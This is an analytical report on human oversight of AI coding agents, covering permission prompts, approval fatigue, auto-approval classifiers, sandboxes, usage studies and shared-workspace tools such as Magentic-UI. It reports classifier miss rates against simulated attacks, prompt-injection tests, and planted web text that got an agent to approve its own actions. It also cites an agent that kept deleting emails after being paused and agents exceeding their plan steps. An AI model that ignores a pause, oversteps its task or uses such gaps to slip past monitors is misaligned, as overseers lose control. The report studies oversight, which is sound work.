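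Besides reducing permission prompts, auto mode encourages Claude to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions, unless the user's request calls for them. This makes sense for a clear task that will run for hours. It is riskier for vague instructions like those in Ji and colleagues' DevOps tests, because the classifier then has to catch misunderstandings that a question might have prevented.

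### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to each request as requests accumulate. As evidence, Anthropic reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented.

The first figure doesn't show how carefully people read the prompts. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If 3% of commands were objectionable, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97%, but so would a user who refused 3% at random.

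The figure for plans is only slightly more informative. A plan contains many choices that a user might want to change, and rejecting it is the normal way to ask for a revision, whereas a command that runs the tests leaves little to disagree about. The contrast between the figures is good evidence that users do not click "yes" to everything, but they may be concentrating on the decisions that interest them.

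Users' efforts to avoid prompts are better evidence that the prompts are a burden. In Anthropic's figures, 62% of users had used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions began in bypass mode. Wu and colleagues note that experienced users turn on automatic approval more often. Some of this is sensible, since users don't need to approve the same harmless test command every time it runs. But bypass mode also removes the prompts for dangerous commands, and Anthropic recommends it only on isolated machines.

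Even an attentive user may not learn enough from a prompt to judge a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on files. For example, someone who approves a command to run a setup script approves whatever code the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself, as with the install command at the hospital.

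More prompts can therefore provide less protection. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with two imaginary guards for the same agent. One asks the user about five actions, and the user reads each request carefully. The other asks about hundreds, and by the three-hundredth the user is approving requests out of habit and approves a malicious one. The paper concludes that the safest number of requests is less than one per action.

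### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic tested how well people catch dangerous commands by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands did not run. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the auto mode classifier.

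The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while people refused only six that the classifier allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
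| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together, the classifier and these people would have caught 943 of the dangerous commands, or 89.6%. That is six more than the classifier alone and 800 more than the people alone. The people refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only about 5% of those it missed, so some of the same commands seem to have been hard for both to catch. The developer Simon Willison pointed out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

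Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The classifier's rate did not change. This pattern fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Anthropic does not say how the study decided when each tester would see that command. If people who clicked through quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, some of the drop would reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue.

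Fatigue within the session also cannot explain most of the misses, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on. They may have been in the habit of approving prompts at work, not understood the command, or reasoned that nothing could go wrong in a test environment. The testers were not in their own codebases and had no files or customers to lose, which could have made them much less careful than usual. Knowing that they were under evaluation could have made them more careful. The experiment is strong evidence that people can miss obvious dangers in a stream of prompts, but 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often a developer would catch a threat to a live system they know well.

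Anthropic was also testing its own product, and its account of the experiment includes no rate of false blocks. That rate matters because a reviewer that refused every command would have caught all 1,053. The 0.4% rate from March makes this a minor worry, but it comes from different commands and an older model.

People did much better in an independent experiment that used fewer, clearer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, described in plain language, seven of which went beyond its assigned tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach.

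The two experiments are not directly comparable. More than a third of the actions in Yan's study were overreach, so participants had good reason to look closely. Some of the overreach was also fairly harmless, and 30 of 34 people in that group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight.

Reducing the number of prompts did not improve people's decisions in Yan's study. For a second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. This group blocked 53.9% of the overreach. A third group wrote standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the overreach that reached them. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of the overreach, so people who wrote their own rules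 were less protected than those in the other two groups.

### Real sessions and simulated attacks

In May and June 2026, Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It examined sessions that its safety system had flagged, from accounts whose owners had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. It also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm graded 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

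These percentages cover only sessions that the system flagged, so they do not show how often harm occurs in each mode overall. If the system flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto mode sessions, serious unrequested harm would appear in 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, which reverses the ranking. Users also chose their own mode. If they preferred manual approval for riskier work, such as changes to a live database, manual approval would look more dangerous than it is. The comparison gives some support to auto mode, but the experiment with testers is better evidence because both reviewers judged the same commands.

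Anthropic also had the safety company Apollo Research test the classifier against simulated attacks inserted into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared one set of successful attacks, and Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then tested the improved classifier on a second set that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

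The result on unseen attacks is more convincing, because Anthropic could adjust the classifier to the attacks it had seen. Neither miss rate applies to ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses and Anthropic describes them as more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an agent reads. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models even in bypass mode, so auto mode had very little left to prevent. Codex's automatic reviewer made a bigger difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, lowering the attacks' success rate from 19.03% with full access to 5.83%. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer.

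### Limiting what a command can reach

A sandbox limits the damage when a person or classifier wrongly approves a command, because the operating system restricts which files and network addresses the command can reach. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex uses a sandbox by default, usually confining the agent to the current project and turning off network access. Claude Code has an optional sandbox for shell commands. A user can combine it with Manual mode and let sandboxed commands run without a prompt or a classifier.

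Sandboxes take more work to maintain. Users have to configure each new capability and make an opening in the sandbox for any task that needs the network or other parts of the computer. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that automatic approval inside a sandbox only works when the sandbox is correctly configured. A sandbox may also not cover some tools. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* warns that the one in Visual Studio Code restricts terminal commands but does not cover every tool.

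A sandbox also does not check whether the user wanted an action it permits. An agent confined to a project folder can still delete a week of unsaved work there. A classifier at least checks whether the user authorized the deletion, so it is reasonable to use both, which Claude Code allows. But neither checks whether the code is right. At the hospital, the agent could change payroll's library version by editing a project file. That edit would normally skip the classifier and stay within the sandbox, so someone would have to notice the mistake in code review.

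Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. It found that people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, but its advice concerns careful review of a few important actions, not a stream of routine prompts. When it launched auto mode, it acknowledged that switching to it from careful manual approval was "arguably a regression". A team can follow the advice by adding ask rules for commands that affect its live systems and leaving the rest to auto mode. The prompts would then be rare enough for someone to read, although the results from Yan's second group suggest that people may still make bad decisions when prompts are rare.

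### Copilot, Kiro and Codex

By late 2026, several of Claude Code's competitors also let a model review the agent's actions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that in commercial agents such a reviewer was often the only alternative to repeated prompts, and that users might have little control over it. The products differ mainly in what happens when the reviewer does not approve an action.

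| Product | What the model reviews | What it approves | What it blocks | What reaches the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Most actions other than reading and editing inside the project | Actions it judges safe and authorized | Actions it judges risky or unauthorized | Ask rules, and prompts after repeated blocks |
| Copilot, assisted permissions | Requests to run commands, open web addresses or use file paths | Clearly safe requests | Nothing | All other requests |
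| Kiro, "Approve for me" | Actions that no rule covers | Actions it judges safe | Actions it judges unsafe | Unclear cases, and prompts after three blocked steps in a row |
| Codex, Auto-review | Requests to go beyond the sandbox | Requests it judges acceptable | Requests that risk serious harm | Cases where the agent stops and asks after a refusal |

Copilot's version, which became generally available in October (GitHub, 2026), leaves every doubtful case to the user. It most resembles the second arrangement in Yan's experiment, where a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The user keeps the final decision, but a dangerous command that the model correctly identifies is stopped only if the user refuses it.

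Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, can also block actions without asking. In *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, Giri and Raina (2026) report usage figures very similar to Anthropic's. In one week, users of Kiro's command-line version approved 97.1% of permission prompts, and 13.4% of sessions began with all tools trusted. Amazon then tried "Approve for me" internally. Rules settled about 70% of actions, and a model reviewed the other 30%. The model sent about 2% of the actions it reviewed to the user and blocked under 1%. That is about 60 questions and fewer than 30 blocks per 10,000 actions overall. The feature is off by default, and Giri and Raina give no figures on how many dangerous actions it misses.

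Codex's reviewer checks fewer actions because it only considers those that would cross the sandbox boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. In a separate test on artificial cases of agents going too far, the reviewer caught 90.3%. Trębacz and colleagues caution that the reviewer does not guarantee security and that it does not check harmful actions inside the sandbox.

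OpenAI's reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's classifier. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer usually gets the results of relevant tool calls and can make its own read-only checks, so it could look up who owns "job abc123" before the agent cancels it. But hostile text in those results can also reach the reviewer, a risk Anthropic's design avoids.

If the reviewer refuses three requests in a row, or ten of the last 50, Codex stops the agent's turn. The user can approve a refused action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again. It takes the user's approval into account but can still refuse if its policy does not let users override that kind of refusal.

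## Who decides what in a coding session: usage records from Claude Code

Permission settings determine what an agent may do without asking, but not how much users leave to it in practice. Anthropic published two studies in 2026 that tried to measure this from records of Claude Code sessions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February) covers how long the agent works, how often users let it run without approvals, and how often the user or the agent stops the work. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June) covers who made the decisions in about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people.

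Turn length comes directly from the logs, but other measures require reading the sessions. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic had Claude, rather than its researchers, read them. Every figure about how hard a task was, why someone stopped or who made a decision therefore depends on Claude's judgment.

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Turn length | Time from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks something or the user stops it | How hard the work was, and how much of the time the agent spent waiting |
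| Full auto-approval | Share of sessions that ran without any manual approval | Whether the user was watching |
| Interruptions | Share of turns that the user cut short | Corrections that the user sent after the turn |
| Clarification questions | How often the agent stopped to ask | Cases where it guessed instead |
| Decision shares | Shares of planning and execution decisions that the user made | How much each decision mattered |

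### How long the agent works

The median turn in the February study lasted about 45 seconds. To study the most ambitious uses, Anthropic looked at the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds. That length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, so the drop may be due to new users with smaller tasks.

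A long turn does not always contain much work. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses Claude Code records from the company's customers, reports a 99.9th-percentile turn length of 94 minutes. But when the researchers looked at a few of the longest runs, they found that one agent had spent over three hours waiting for an automated build and another only checked something every ten minutes. A short turn can also contain a lot of work, because a faster model finishes the same job sooner and an agent can divide a job among several helper agents working at once.

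### Approvals and interruptions by experience

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns for users with around 10 sessions to about 9% for more experienced users.

These figures date from before auto mode, when Claude Code asked for approval by default. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the rise in auto-approval may come from users changing a default they disliked. Now that Anthropic has made auto mode the default for most users, the auto-approval rate would be a much weaker sign of how much people trust the agent.

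The study also did not follow a fixed group of users from their first session to their 750th. The auto-approval figures pool everyone who signed up after September 19, 2025, and anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been unusual from the start. Suppose a fifth of new users are enthusiasts who auto-approve 40% of their sessions from the first day, while the rest auto-approve 15% and never reach 750 sessions. The average would rise from 20% among new users to 40% at 750 sessions without anyone changing their behaviour.

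### Why the agent stops and why users interrupt

On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. Users also interrupted more as tasks became harder, but the increase was smaller. Claude asked more often than users interrupted, especially on the hardest tasks. Anthropic had Claude group the reasons for each kind of stop. These were the most common:

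| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
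| To get approval before an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

In 48% of its stops, the agent asked the user to choose between approaches or clarify a vague request. Only these stops are clearly about what the user wants. The others mostly concern facts, access or permission. At least 14% of users' interruptions happened because the person had enough help or wanted to take over, so an interruption doesn't always mean the agent made a mistake.

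The rising number of questions on hard tasks suggests that Claude's uncertainty is somewhat related to real difficulty. As Anthropic points out, this doesn't show that Claude asks at the right moments, because the records don't count the times it should have asked and didn't. A question also may not always make the agent wait. Alders (2026), in *Claude Code*, describes a July 1 release that let the agent continue if the user had not answered within 60 seconds.

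### SWE-chat, an independent set of sessions

Researchers outside Anthropic can check some of these results with public data. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from 589 users between January and September 2026. The users had installed Entire, a tool that saves agent sessions alongside the code, and chosen to make their records public. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, and the figures below for turns, questions and interruptions cover only those sessions.

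In both sources, most turns are short and a few are very long. In SWE-chat, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users.

In SWE-chat, users interrupted Claude Code more often than it asked for clarification, which it did in only about 3% of turns. Anthropic found the reverse. Part of the difference may arise because Baumann and colleagues appear to count uses of Claude Code's dedicated question tool, which would miss a question at the end of an ordinary message. The mix of work may matter too, because agents in SWE-chat asked more often when the request was to write or change code (6.8% of turns) than when it was to explain or test code (2.7%). Anthropic's finding may therefore not hold for every group of users.

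SWE-chat also reports that users pushed back after about 46% of prompts by correcting the agent's work, rejecting it or reporting that it had failed. That is about ten times the rate of interruptions, so interruptions alone greatly understate how often users correct the agent. The 46% figure is rough because a small language model labeled the messages, and it agreed with human judgments on whether a message was pushback in only 79 of 100 test cases. If errors were equally common across the dataset and all went in one direction, the true rate could be as low as 25% or as high as 67%. The definition of pushback also includes users who changed their minds. Even at 25%, users would correct the agent after a turn more than five times as often as they interrupted it.

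In SWE-chat, 14.7% of interrupted turns ended just as the agent presented a finished plan, although presenting plans made up only 0.1% of all tool calls. These users were probably revising the plan before the agent changed any code, rather than correcting work in progress.

Users still directed the agent when it wrote nearly all the code. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code the user kept, and users pushed back about as often in these sessions as in others.

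SWE-chat has its own biases. It covers early adopters with public projects, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own codebase. It also omits sessions in which the user abandoned the agent's work entirely. Anthropic's records are much broader, but outsiders cannot inspect them. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that analyses published by AI companies often answer the company's questions rather than those of outside researchers. In a pilot, Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies, but it still collected the data.

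### Planning and execution decisions

For the June study, Claude listed the meaningful decisions in each session and classified each as planning (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done) or execution (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run). Claude then credited each decision to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

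Suppose the developer at the hospital writes, "Billing's invoice-date test is failing. Upgrade the date library, and stop when the test passes." The developer has made three planning decisions: to fix this fault, to fix it by upgrading, and to treat a passing test as success. The agent makes a fourth by upgrading every program that uses the library, not just billing. It also decides which install command to run, how to rewrite the lines that the new version broke, where to put a new function and which tests to run first. The developer makes one execution decision by telling the agent to keep the old function names. In total, the developer makes three of the four planning decisions (75%) and one of the five execution decisions (20%), which is close to the averages.

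From these shares, the developer appears to have controlled the plan, but the agent's single planning decision would assign payroll's night shifts to the wrong day. The measure gives that decision the same weight as any other. The classifier might also label it an execution decision, since it amounts to choosing which files to change. The developer's share of planning decisions would then be 100%, even though the session itself was the same.

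Under this measure, a choice also counts as the user's even when the agent's advice determined it. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), analysts took the agent's preferred option 86% of the time, although the researchers had assigned that preference at random. If users treat the options in Claude's questions similarly, some of the choices in their 70% share simply follow the agent's preference.

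The number of actions Claude took per prompt varied with who made the decisions. The average was about 10. It was about 8 when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

People with more expertise in the task also got more work from each prompt. Experts got about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output per prompt, compared with about five actions and 600 words for novices. Claude rated expertise on a five-point scale, based on how precisely users gave directions, what they asked it to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. The rating covers expertise in the task rather than programming skill, so an accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if they know exactly which rules an accounting script must enforce.

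Much of this gap may come from other differences between the sessions. Anthropic found that each step up the scale was associated with 9% more actions after controlling for the kind of work, its estimated value, the user's occupation, the month and the model family. That compounds to about 41% more actions over the four steps from novice to expert, compared with 140% in the raw figures. The rating is also partly circular, because a precise and detailed prompt makes the user look more expert and gives the agent more to do.

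The June study leaves out non-interactive use, such as scripts that start Claude Code automatically, which Anthropic says is a substantial share of activity. Nobody is available to make decisions during these runs, so the 70% and 20% shares probably do not apply to them. Session records can also miss decisions that people make outside the session. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice (2026)* found that developers' oversight starts with configuration and planning and continues through checking the results.

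### Monitoring or repair

Anthropic interprets the rise in both auto-approval and interruption as a sign that new users approve each action, while experienced users let the agent work, watch it and step in when something goes wrong. But the same figures could mean that experienced users check less, notice problems later and have more to repair. They may also take on harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions under either interpretation.

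Refusing a permission prompt also stops the agent, so more interruptions do not necessarily mean more stops overall. In March, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of prompts, which means they refused 7%. At that rate, a new user who sees three prompts per turn would refuse about 21 prompts in 100 turns. If they also interrupted five turns, they would stop the agent about 26 times. An experienced user who auto-approves everything and interrupts nine turns would stop it nine times. If the study did not count refusals as interruptions, total stops could have fallen even though interruptions nearly doubled.

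The timing of interruptions would help distinguish monitoring from repair. A user who is watching should stop the agent soon after it goes wrong, when there is little to undo, while one who isn't should find the mistake later, often after the turn has ended, and spend more time reversing it. A good study would follow the same people as they gained experience and compare tasks of similar difficulty. It would record when each error occurred, when the user noticed it and how much work they discarded. It would also have to find the errors that users missed, since someone who checks nothing may rarely interrupt the agent or repair its work.

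The evidence so far is mixed. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed, but people may overestimate how closely they watch. Anthropic reports that the share of Claude Code sessions devoted to fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, which is weak evidence against a growing repair burden. However, models improved over the same months, and the figure does not separate experienced users from new ones, or faults the agent caused from older ones.

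Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed behaviour more directly in *Looks Fine to Me*, tracking the gaze and on-screen activity of 36 people doing Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent produced correct code, a visible failure or a hidden defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while remaining confident. In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, one described browsing YouTube while Codex worked. The study did not compare people by how long they had used agents, but it suggests even users who monitor the agent will mostly catch problems that are easy to see.

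SWE-chat gives another reason not to treat frequent corrections as evidence of careful checking. Where the agent wrote nearly all the code, an automated scan found 0.47 new security problems per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 where the person and agent both contributed. Users pushed back about equally often in both cases. The projects may have differed in other ways, and a third of the problems were one type of fault in how projects specify their automated build steps.

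### Whether models could handle more autonomy

Anthropic concludes from the February study that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". Part of its evidence is that the longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model. This is a good reason to think that turn length also depends on other things, such as product improvements and users' growing ambitions, but it doesn't show that the models could have handled more autonomy. Anthropic also found that Claude Code's success rate on its employees' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Better models alone could explain both changes.

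METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI models can complete, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic accepts that the two measures are not directly comparable, but takes them together as a sign that the model could work with more autonomy than it does. METR's figure is the time a person would need, not how long the model runs, so an agent working seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes. A 50% chance of success is also too low for most work that nobody will check. And many turns are presumably short because the request was small, rather than because the user was reluctant to let the agent continue.

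Newer figures have the same problem of comparing running time with human work. Baumann and colleagues contrast their 55-minute turns with a later METR estimate of 12 hours of human work. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Unused autonomy may well have grown since February, but such comparisons cannot establish how much there is.

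A shortage of human attention is better evidence than turn length that agents could do more. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) summarises a study that Anthropic published in October about its own staff. In interactive sessions, Claude was idle about 80% of the time, waiting for a person. Turn length excludes this waiting because it covers only the time when the agent is working. Giving agents more autonomy could reduce the delay, but it would also increase the amount of unchecked work. Even non-technical staff would already need more than half of their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

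Researchers could test whether the extra autonomy is usable by randomly assigning similar tasks to different levels of autonomy and counting the finished work, errors and later repairs. Users may still have good reasons to keep some control. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig (2026)*, 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review and 12 about losing their understanding of the code. A more capable model might introduce fewer bugs, but its users could still lose track of how their software works.

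## Stepping in while the agent works: Magentic-UI and shared workspaces

Users can keep some control over an agent while it works. They can pause it, redirect it, edit its plan, or do a step themselves and then hand control back. Some users interrupted Claude Code because they wanted to do the next step themselves.

Stopping is usually the easy part. An agent chooses its next action from the text it has accumulated so far, and a change that the user makes by hand does not automatically appear in that text. Suppose an agent is booking an employee's shuttle to work:

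| What the user does | Example | What the agent must know to continue correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Stops the agent as it submits a form | Whether the form went through, and whether anything has changed since |
| Redirects | Writes "take the 8:30 instead" | Which earlier instructions still apply, and what it has to undo |
| Edits the plan | Deletes the step that books the return trip | Which steps are done, and whether the rest still fit together |
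| Takes over a step | Picks a seat by hand | That the user is choosing the seat, so it should not choose one too |
| Hands back | Presses "resume" | What the user did, how the page looks now and what is left to do |

The agent needs the most information when the user hands control back. A screenshot may show that seat 14 is selected but not that the user selected it, so an agent that sees only the page could treat the seat as its own mistake and change it. Pausing also works only if the agent stops, and in one case an agent that was deleting a user's emails did not.

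### How Magentic-UI shares a task

Microsoft researchers built Magentic-UI, an open-source prototype, to study this kind of control. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents that browse the web, run code and handle files. A coordinating agent, the Orchestrator, assigns each step to one of these agents or to the user, whom it treats as another member of the team.

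The Orchestrator starts by writing a plan, asking a question first if the request is unclear. The plan lists the steps in ordinary sentences, which the user can rewrite, discuss or accept, and nothing runs until the user accepts it. This format is easy to edit but cannot include branches or parallel steps. Accepting a plan also gives the user less control than it seems to, because the agents often did more within a step than its description called for.

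During the task, the user sees a live browser next to a log of the agents' actions. The user can click into the browser at any point to pause the agents and take over a step, such as choosing a seat or solving a CAPTCHA. The interface then asks the user to tell the agents about any changes, so the user has to supply some of the information in the last row of the table and may forget to do so.

*CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension that collects this information automatically. It shows each proposed action for up to five seconds and carries it out unless the user objects, which is close to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. If the user takes over, the extension records their clicks and typing. A language model removes irrelevant actions and rewrites the rest in the same form as the agent's, so the agent has them in its history when it resumes.

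On 27 web tasks, an agent using GPT-4o succeeded 48% of the time alone and 95% of the time with a person's help. The person took 15.2% of the steps. People working alone succeeded 89% of the time, so adding the agent gained them six points, or fewer than two tasks. Three of the researchers acted as the users.

Magentic-UI's Orchestrator can also ask the user for help during a task, but its instructions are to do its best with the other agents first. This avoids needless interruptions but could delay questions about the goal. Gulati and colleagues found that such questions quickly lose their value in short tasks.

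A component called the action guard checks each action before it runs. Developers label every type of action in advance as always, never or possibly irreversible. The user must approve actions that are always irreversible, such as uploading a file, but not those that never are, such as scrolling. If an action might be irreversible, such as clicking a button, a model decides whether the user must approve it. Unlike Claude Code's permission classifier, this model cannot block an action itself.

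None of the 24 simulated attacks succeeded against the default settings. With the protections off, text planted on a web page got the agent to log into its own interface and approve its own actions.

At the end, the user receives an answer and any files the agents made. The user can check the answer by opening the log and screenshots for each step or by asking follow-up questions. A question that requires new actions starts another round of planning.

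### What users added in the experiments

Mozannar and colleagues tested how useful a user's help was on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that can require browsing, reading files or running code. A language model played the user, commenting on plans, responding to requests for help, and giving a final answer if Magentic-UI did not.

The agents used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and answered 30.3% of the questions correctly without a user. They reached 42.6% with a simulated user running on o4-mini, a stronger model, and 51.9% with one running on GPT-4o that had notes on how to solve each question. Current models would presumably score much higher alone, so these results are weak evidence of how much a user would improve today's agents' scores.

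Magentic-UI asked the user with notes for help on only 10% of questions, which Mozannar and colleagues take as a sign that even light involvement can help a lot. But this user also supplied the final answer to 18% of the questions, and the notes often contained the answer. If all those answers were right and the agents would have got those questions wrong without help, the user's answers would account for 18 of the 21.6 points gained. The result with o4-mini is better evidence because that user had no notes, though some of the gain could still come from a stronger model answering questions itself.

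The researchers also had 12 people use Magentic-UI for an hour. Each supervised three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes in a spreadsheet, and working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. They rated the system 74.58 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. Nine found it easy to use, but only five wanted to use it frequently.

Many participants edited the plan to add their own preferences, although three were disappointed when the system did not apply their changes. Participants took over when the agents were slow or wrong, for example when an agent searched for hotels in a blog post. Five wanted more clarification questions for vague tasks. Some checked the results much more carefully than others. One person reviewed the code and every screenshot, while another noticed that the aquarium prices did not come from the official website but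 trusted them anyway. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether these controls improved the work.

### Returning to an earlier step

Four of the 12 participants wanted to go back to a completed step, change it and run the task again from there. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes VibeTrace, a system that makes this possible for the coding agent OpenCode. VibeTrace draws the agent's actions as a branching diagram with failures in red. The user can choose any earlier action, add a correction and continue on a new branch.

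One user had an agent build a web app that suggests meals. The agent settled the features with him but then chose colours he disliked. He started a new branch from the point just before it began building and told it to agree on the design with him first. The agent then asked him several questions about style, and he did not have to repeat the discussion of features. Branching avoids part of the hand-back problem because it keeps the history the user still wants and leaves out the rejected work. It cannot reverse effects outside the project, such as a sent email.

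The diagrams also made past runs easier to understand. Twenty people answered ten questions about recorded runs, such as where an error occurred, using diagrams for half and ordinary logs for the rest. They were right 95% of the time with diagrams and 76% with logs, and took 44 seconds per question instead of 100. This is good evidence that the diagrams help people find errors, but the study did not test whether people then corrected the agent more successfully.

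Eight experienced users also tried VibeTrace on two programming tasks. They typically started from the conversation, used the overview to find the relevant part, and opened only those details rather than monitoring everything the agent did. One valued being able to ask about the agent's current state "without having to stop it". Users can stay informed this way without interrupting the work or risking a mistake when handing control back to the agent.

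Selective reading works best when the diagram marks the right steps. VibeTrace marks failed actions, but the hospital's agent could upgrade payroll's library without any command failing. As in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, users would be more likely to find the visible failures than the hidden defect.

### Editing while the agent continues

With pausing and going back, the user and agent take turns. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, studied what happens when the user and agent work at the same time. They built an agent that designs web pages step by step in Figma, a design program, while the user watches and edits the same canvas.

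Ten professional designers tried the first version. The agent compared the canvas before and after each round of work but did not separate its own changes from the user's, so it sometimes misread or reversed the user's edits. Designers who experienced this stopped intervening while the agent worked.

The second version, CLEO, keeps separate summaries of what the user and the agent did. It changes its plan only when the user's edits conflict with the plan or suggest a new direction. Twelve designers used CLEO for two tasks and reviewed recordings of their sessions in interviews on a second day. They worked alongside the agent in 34% of the 255 turns, gave it new instructions or tasks in 27%, and stopped it in 7%. They also watched it in 70% and left it alone in 69%, often doing both in the same turn.

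What they expected from the agent depended on the kind of edit:

- They wanted it to **adopt** an edit that demonstrated what they had in mind. Several found it easier to adjust spacing by hand than to describe it.
- They wanted it to **carry on** when they copied an unfinished design, or a piece of one, to develop separately.
- They wanted it to **leave a part to them** when they completed one of its remaining subtasks themselves.

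Designers mostly joined in when they had no other work and found editing easier than explaining. When they didn't know what the agent could do, they tended to watch it first. Even with good tracking, an edit can be ambiguous, since someone who enlarges one button may want every button enlarged or only that one. The study analysed what designers did and expected but didn't assess how accurately CLEO interpreted their edits.

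People also edit directly in other kinds of work. In *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024), 99 people planned trips, analysed data or wrote about research with an agent in a shared workspace. They took 21% to 32% of their actions directly in the workspace rather than through messages. The agent received a notification whenever the shared content changed. In a separate comparison, 70% of participants preferred this arrangement to one that forced them to take turns.

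### A change the agent does not notice

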